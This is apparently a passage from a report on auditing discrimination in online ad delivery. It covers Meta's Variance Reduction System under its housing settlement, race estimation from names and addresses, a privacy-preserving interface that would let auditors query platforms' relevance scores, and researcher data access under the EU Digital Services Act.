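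The team used six ads: one for a hair product stereotypically associated with Black women, one for golf, two for colleges, one for insurance and one for a financial product. Each version had a $20 budget, ran for 24 hours and received at least 1,100 impressions. The audiences were lists of 30,000 North Carolina voters with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each ad was tested on three audiences for race and three for sex, making 36 pairs.

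VRS clearly reduced racial variance. In all 18 race pairs, the variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it, and in 15 it fell below 5%. The variance by sex needed less correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without VRS.

The ads with VRS also reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02%. These figures largely describe the same result, because reaching 9.82% fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 11%. An advertiser could spend more to make up the difference, but then the advertiser would pay for the correction instead of Meta.

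To look for levelling down, Imana and colleagues examined the hair-product ad more closely. In four of its six pairs, both groups they compared saw less of the ad under VRS. In another pair, one group saw much less of it without a matching increase for the other. This shows that levelling down can happen in practice, but six pairs for one ad can't show how often it happens to housing ads.

Meta had extended VRS voluntarily to US employment and credit ads by October 2023, so the team also ran the hair-product ad under those labels:

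| Label on the hair-product ad | Impressions going to Black users | Approximate variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60–65% | 18–23% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% | 13–18% |
| Housing | 43–44% | 1–2% |

The variances in the table are based on the team's estimate that the eligible audience was 42% Black. Meta had said that all three kinds of ad used the same system, but the settlement set targets only for housing. The team concludes that Meta applies a laxer standard where the law doesn't bind it. This is the most likely explanation, because the system strongly corrected delivery of the same ad when it was labeled as housing. But the conclusion rests on one ad and three audiences, and the ad was not for a job or a loan.

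### Weak points in the experiment

Outsiders can't see the eligible ratio that Meta uses, so the team estimated it by averaging the audiences of all the ads it ran with VRS, which gave 42% Black and 58% white. This method is partly circular, because results tend to lie close to their own average. If VRS had steered every ad towards the wrong audience, the team would still have found a low variance.

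A separate check makes that unlikely. Meta can't match every voter on an uploaded list to an account, and it matched more of the white voters than the Black ones. The team calculated from Meta's audience size estimates that 43% of the matched voters were Black and 57% were white. Using 43% as the baseline would change each variance by only one percentage point. The check is somewhat imprecise because Meta reports audience sizes as ranges and the team used the midpoints.

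The finding on cost is less certain. Two identical ads aimed at the same people would have competed with each other, so the team ran the two versions on different audiences, one of which might have attracted more competing bids. Random selection and repeated trials make a consistent bias unlikely, but this design lacks the control that makes the team's earlier paired audits strong.

The housing label may also do more than switch on VRS, and the team would have attributed any other effects of the label to VRS. The employment and credit runs could help test this. If reach fell as much under those labels, where VRS made only a weak correction, something other than the correction would probably be responsible.

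VRS began to take effect only after a few hours, a substantial part of a 24-hour campaign, so a landlord who runs an ad for a month might see a different cost.

The team later issued a correction because it had miscalculated reach and cost for men in the hair-product results, but it says its conclusions did not change. Three of the four pairs that showed levelling down compared men with women, so readers should rely on the corrected version. The team has also released its data in *Research Outputs from External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), so other researchers can check the calculations.

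### Splitting the budget instead

The team tried a simpler alternative to find out whether the loss of reach was unavoidable. It divided each $20 budget into four campaigns of $5, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 ad using VRS. In 36 comparisons, the split campaigns nearly always reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person.

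This suggests that Meta could have met the settlement's aims more cheaply. Splitting the money equally would also be easier to explain to an advertiser than a hidden multiplier. But the comparison is again between ads with the housing label and ads that didn't use VRS, so other effects of the label could account for some of the gain. The team also acknowledges that an equal split of the money doesn't guarantee equal impressions.

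Most advertisers couldn't use budget splitting themselves, because they don't know the race of the people in their audience and Meta doesn't let them target US housing, employment or credit ads by sex. The team proposes that Meta split the budget for them, using the same estimates of race that it uses for VRS. Meta would then have to sort individual users by race and buy ads for each group separately. The Justice Department had accused Meta of intentional discrimination partly for classifying users by protected traits, so Meta's lawyers might well prefer a system that uses race only in aggregate measurements. The experiment is a good reason to look for cheaper methods, but budget splitting would need legal review before Meta could adopt it.

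### Meta's position and the end of the settlement

Meta has presented VRS as a success. Austin wrote in 2023 that it would help distribute ads more equitably, and the company later announced that it had met the agreed standards. Meta (2023) also acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect how ads reach different groups even without discriminatory targeting. The company thus accepted much of the mechanism that outside auditors had described, but did not concede that it was unlawful. Austin's post predates the team's evaluation and does not discuss how VRS affects reach or cost.

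The settlement's four-year term ended on June 27, 2026, and there is no sign that the parties extended it. As of December 2026, Meta is therefore very probably no longer under a court-supervised duty to run VRS or pay for reviews. It is unclear whether the company still runs the system.

The public record of the reviews stops before the settlement ended. In December 2023, Meta promised in Austin's post to publish further reports there, but the post had no later update as of July 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*, lists five reports, the last of which Guidehouse revised in December 2024. The department last updated the page in January 2025. Under the four-month schedule, Guidehouse should have reviewed about five more periods before the settlement ended, so the public can't tell from that page whether Meta kept meeting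 its targets. If VRS still operates on housing ads, it now does so voluntarily, as it already did on job and credit ads, with no agreed targets or outside reviewer.

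## Limits of outside testing and access under the EU Digital Services Act

With Meta's settlement over, an outsider who wants to check its ad delivery has to act as an ordinary advertiser. Heidemann's team calls this a black-box audit because the auditor sees none of the platform's code, internal data or scores. Such audits have found skew, but the team thinks the method is reaching its limits and has proposed that platforms let approved auditors query their algorithms directly. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a right to internal data, but no clear right to run such queries.

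### What a black-box audit can't measure

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2022), in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, argue that auditors most need to examine the relevance estimator, the algorithm that predicts how likely a user is to engage with an ad or post. On Facebook, it produces the estimated action rate. Auditors who run paired ads cannot see those predictions and have to infer their effect from who received each ad. Such tests took years to develop. The first evidence of biased ad delivery came in 2013, but researchers did not trace such bias to a platform's algorithm until 2019.

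Inferring viewers' sex from their location also loses information. In the 2021 job-ad audit, Imana and colleagues could not assign a sex to 31% to 43% of LinkedIn impressions, because LinkedIn had withheld the county. For the Domino's ad in the earlier calculation, this excluded 332 of 806 impressions, so women's true share could have been anywhere from 29% to 70%. The team assumed that the missing viewers resembled the others. This assumption is plausible, and both ads in a pair lost similar proportions, so much of any error should cancel out.

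In the LinkedIn trials with published counts, the team could assign a sex to only 305 to 512 impressions per ad. With 450 impressions for each ad, a gap must be about 6.5 percentage points to be statistically significant, and a single trial would miss a real gap of that size about half the time. The LinkedIn results are therefore good evidence against a very large skew but weak evidence against a modest one.

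Larger samples cost more. The 2021 study took several months to prepare and used close to $5,000 in ads, and an earlier audit of political ads on Facebook cost up to $13,000. Each new subject also needs a new audit design. The job-ad audit relied on finding employers with similar vacancies but different workforces, a method that can't be used to test housing ads. The team suggested that platforms give auditors a discount, but recognised that advertisers might pose as auditors to get it.

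Platforms can also obstruct outside audits. Imana and colleagues report that Facebook blocked accounts belonging to New York University's Ad Observatory, made interface changes that broke auditing tools, and threatened legal action against researchers who collected data from its site. A platform could also treat an auditor's ads differently without disclosing it. Imana and colleagues publish their methods and draw their audiences from the same North Carolina voter rolls, so Meta could probably recognise the team's tests. There is no evidence that Meta has altered delivery in response.

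### Estimating race from names and addresses

Only a few US states include race in their public voter rolls. Elsewhere, an auditor can estimate race from surnames and locations using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), as Meta does. In their June 2025 paper on inferred attributes, Imana and colleagues showed that errors in these estimates make skew look smaller than it is.

The team applied BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race was on record. With the same 50% threshold as Meta, about 47% of the people BISG labelled Black were white, and about 14% of those it labelled white were Black.

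Suppose an algorithm shows a job ad to Black users 13% less often than a neutral algorithm would, and to white users 13% more often. A second ad has no skew. If the auditor knows everyone's race and targets equal numbers of each group, the first ad's audience will be 43.5% Black and the second's 50%. If the auditor uses BISG with the error rates above, nearly half of the "Black" list is white, and the first ad's audience will appear to be 47.8% Black. The measured gap between the ads shrinks from 6.5 percentage points to 2.2. With 2,000 impressions per ad, only the larger gap would be clearly significant.

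If the algorithm has no skew, mislabelling people's race does not create one on average, because both groups receive both ads at the same rates. An auditor who finds skew using estimated race can therefore take the result seriously, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the algorithm has no skew.

Heidemann and colleagues propose a way to correct for errors in BISG, which infers race from surname and location. An auditor who knows the error rates can use the platform's reported totals to calculate how strongly the algorithm favours one group, then estimate how many viewers were Black or white. In simulations with an audience of 10,000, audits that ignored the errors missed skew when Black users received the ad at between 74% and 92% of the neutral rate, but corrected audits detected it.

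The team has tested the correction only in simulation, and it accounts for the average error but not for the uncertainty around it. It can also cause false alarms, because it magnifies chance differences between the two audiences along with real ones, and the significance test treats the corrected numbers as if the auditor had observed them directly. Until someone tries the method on real ads, it is better suited to flagging possible skew than to proving it. A stricter threshold is a safer improvement. Raising it from 50% to 70% cut the share of voters labeled Black who were really white from 47% to 38%, but it also excludes people whose names and addresses are weaker evidence of their race, which makes a large enough audience more expensive to build.

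### How a platform-supported audit would work

The team's 2022 proposal, which appeared in a journal in 2023, would avoid much of this guesswork by giving approved auditors a private interface to the relevance estimator. An audit would have four steps:

1. The auditor uploads an ad and a separate list of people for each demographic group. These people could be volunteers who have told the auditor their sex, race and qualifications.
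2. The platform scores the ad's relevance to each person, using the same algorithm as in normal operation. It holds constant temporary factors such as the time of day.
3. The platform counts how many people in each group received each score, adds random noise to every count, and returns the resulting histograms.
4. The auditor tests whether the groups' scores differ.

The auditor would not see the platform's code, its training data, or any individual's score. Those scores could reveal private facts. For example, a high score for a disability insurance ad might suggest that the person is disabled or cares for someone who is.

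The noise provides differential privacy, the same kind of protection that Meta used for its race estimates. For any set of possible results $S$, and any two groups $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ by one person, the procedure $M$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D_1)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_2)\in S]$$

The platform adds noise to each count, drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon$, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more noise and so more privacy. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, the noise changes each count by about one person on average.

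For job ads, the team uses a fairness standard called equality of opportunity. Qualified people should have the same chance of receiving each score, whichever group they belong to. If $P_{a,y}$ is the proportion of qualified people in group $a$ who receive score $y$, the algorithm passes when

$$\max_{a_1,a_2,y}\left|P_{a_1,y}-P_{a_2,y}\right| \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest gap the auditor will tolerate.

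### The cost of privacy

Noise makes the results less precise, so the auditor needs more people. Let $|A|$ be the number of groups, $|Y|$ the number of possible scores, and $\delta$ the acceptable probability of error. Imana and colleagues show that the following numbers of qualified people in each group are enough:

$$n \ge \frac{2}{\alpha^2}\ln\frac{2|A||Y|}{\delta} \quad \text{without privacy}$$

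$$n \ge \frac{8}{\alpha^2}\ln\frac{3|A||Y|}{\delta} \quad \text{with privacy}$$

In the team's example, there are two groups and 100 possible scores, the tolerated gap is 0.2, and the auditor wants 95% confidence. Without privacy, the audit needs

$$\frac{2}{0.2^2}\ln\frac{2\times2\times100}{0.05}=50\ln 8{,}000\approx 450$$

people per group. With privacy, it needs

$$\frac{8}{0.2^2}\ln\frac{3\times2\times100}{0.05}=200\ln 12{,}000\approx 1{,}879$$

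or about 4.2 times as many. Most of the increase comes from the way the proof divides the permitted error. It reserves half for the noise, which leaves half for chance variation in who is in the sample, and halving the permitted sampling error quadruples the sample. The team proves that the increase can never exceed 6.34 times.

Protecting privacy may require fewer people than this. The second formula covers any $\varepsilon$ above $\alpha/2$, which is 0.1 in this example, and the noise at 0.1 is ten times as large as at 1. A calculation that uses the same inequalities but reserves less of the permitted error for noise shows that about 650 people per group are enough when $\varepsilon$ is 1. The larger figure matters when an auditor reuses the same volunteers, because each query uses up part of a total privacy budget. If ten ads share a total $\varepsilon$ of 1 equally, each gets only 0.1.

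A tolerated gap of 0.2 is large, however. Reducing it to 0.05 would raise the required sample to about 30,100 people per group with privacy protections, or 7,190 without them. Any university team would find it hard to recruit that many qualified volunteers.

A more serious problem with the test itself is that it compares the groups one score at a time. If men's scores were spread evenly from 51 to 100 and women's from 1 to 50, every man would outscore every woman, but the groups would differ by only 2 percentage points at each score, so the algorithm would easily pass. Auditors can avoid this by comparing the proportion of each group that scores above each level, which the paper describes for continuous scores. In this example, the difference at 50 would be 100 percentage points. With $\varepsilon$ at 1, adding up the noisy counts would typically introduce an error of 14 people or fewer,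 under 1% of a group of 1,879, so the noise added for privacy would not prevent auditors from using the better test.

These calculations suggest that noisy totals are good enough for many audits if the auditor knows how the platform added the noise, which was the team's concern about Meta's housing-ad system. Audits also need accurate data. Facebook once gave academics faulty data through a research partnership called Social Science One, and this damaged studies based on the data more than random noise of a known size would have.

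### What the proposal assumes

The sample-size result requires random samples from each group, and volunteers may differ from other users. The platform could draw the sample instead, but then the auditor would depend on it for both the sample and the scores. The auditor must also know who is qualified, which is feasible for a delivery job that requires a driving licence but harder for a job with vaguer requirements. The team had not built a prototype when it published the proposal, because that would require a platform's cooperation.

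The biggest assumption is that the platform honestly runs its usual algorithm. Imana and colleagues argue that legal penalties would discourage cheating, and cite Volkswagen's punishment for violating emissions rules. But Volkswagen's cars had passed official laboratory tests by detecting them, and independent tests on the road helped expose the fraud. This is a good reason to keep running black-box audits alongside platform-supported ones. If a platform reported equal scores for men and women but paired ads still reached different audiences, auditors would know to investigate.

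Paired ads are also necessary because relevance scores alone don't determine delivery. An auditor who examined only the relevance estimator could miss skew that arises in bidding, or find unequal scores that a system like Meta's Variance Reduction System later corrects.

### What the Digital Services Act provides

Imana and colleagues presented their framework as a way to carry out the DSA, which the EU adopted in 2022. The act requires very large platforms to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year. These risks include harm to the right to non-discrimination, and platforms must consider how their systems for selecting and presenting ads contribute to them. Research on discriminatory ad delivery should therefore qualify for access under the act if it concerns risks in the EU.

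The act offers several kinds of access:

| Provision | Who can use it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Article 39, ad repository | Anyone | Each ad's content, sponsor, dates, targeting and number of people reached |
| Article 40(12), public data | Independent researchers, including those at non-profits | Data already visible on the platform |
| Article 40(4), vetted access | Approved researchers at research organisations | Internal data needed for a specific project |
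| Articles 40(3), 69 and 72, supervision | Regulators, sometimes with outside experts | Explanations of algorithms and, for the European Commission, access to them |

Researchers can use the ad repository to study targeting but not to prove that delivery is skewed. The act doesn't require a breakdown of viewers by sex or race, and most ads, like those in the truck drivers' complaint against Meta, have no matching ad to compare them with. Public data are also limited, because an ordinary page doesn't show who could have seen an ad but didn't.

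Vetted access is much more promising. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025) sets out the procedure and lists examples of data that researchers may request, including user profiles, records of what individuals saw and how they responded, advertising prices, and the results of platforms' own experiments. With such records, an auditor could measure the eligible audience directly instead of inferring sex from location. The auditor could also request the platform's relevance scores, if the platform kept them.

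Neither the act nor the Commission's rules explicitly let a researcher submit a new ad and have the platform score it. Article 40(4) grants access to "data", and a platform may object that it has no score for an ad that no one has run until it calculates one. Researchers could reply that the act allows access through programming interfaces, and that the Commission's rules leave room for other arrangements that a platform would set up. But the query interface Heidemann's team wants would have a stronger legal basis under Article 72, which lets the Commission order access to algorithms and appoint independent experts to help it.

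To get vetted access, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. A journalist or commercial auditor without such an affiliation would not qualify. The rules do not expressly limit applicants to Europe, and they allow transfers of personal data to other countries. The University of Southern California could therefore probably apply, but it could not use this route to study job ads shown only to Americans.

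Race would remain difficult to study. Researchers who want data on it must show that EU privacy law permits them to use such sensitive information, and a platform may not have it. Volunteers who state their own race, as in the team's proposal, would help when a platform lacks this data.

The DSA also requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit each year. These auditors can demand all relevant data, which is broader access than Guidehouse had under Meta's settlement. They assess whether the company has met its duties under the act, but the act does not require them to test delivery with matched ads.

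### Access in 2025 and 2026

Vetted access became available on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025). Researchers apply to a national regulator, and the regulator in the country where the platform is established decides. For Meta, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers who want only public data apply directly to the platform, as the regulator explains in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

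The regulator has 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a request, and can take longer if it gives reasons. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. It may argue that sharing the data would endanger trade secrets, but the European Commission says commercial considerations should lead to safer ways of providing access, not automatic refusal. A dispute that goes through mediation could last about eight months from the original application, without counting extensions, while a paired-ad trial takes a day once the auditor has designed it.

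Two months after vetted access opened, *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) still found "significant legal, technical, and organizational barriers" to research. That was too early to judge the system, because the regulator's first deadline had not yet passed. It is unclear whether anyone has since used it to audit ad delivery for discrimination.

Enforcement over researcher access has concentrated on public data. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain such data. That December, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. The Commission has also settled some of its other concerns about Meta by accepting the company's commitments to make it easier for users to report content and challenge moderation decisions (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments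 under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*), but these changes would not give auditors more data.

The European Commission's latest action concerns scam ads. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, it said that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of these ads, which had generated billions of impressions in the EU. Meta can still respond, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The same duties also apply to discriminatory ad delivery, so the Commission could investigate skewed ads without waiting for a researcher to obtain access.

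### The proposed US law

The closest American counterpart is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill that would require platforms with at least 25 million monthly users to share data with approved researchers. The National Science Foundation, a federal research agency, would vet the researchers and their projects. Senators introduced the bill in December 2022, shortly before that Congress ended, and again in 2023. It lapsed both times, and Congress does not appear to have passed it since.

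Heidemann's team had hoped that the European law would influence American policy even if the bill failed. Companies have made some voluntary changes. YouTube, for example, announced a programme for academic researchers in July 2022, around the time the EU was adopting the DSA. But Imana and colleagues found that the YouTube programme and a similar one at Facebook offered only public material such as videos, posts and comments, and did not let researchers examine how the platforms chose what each person saw.
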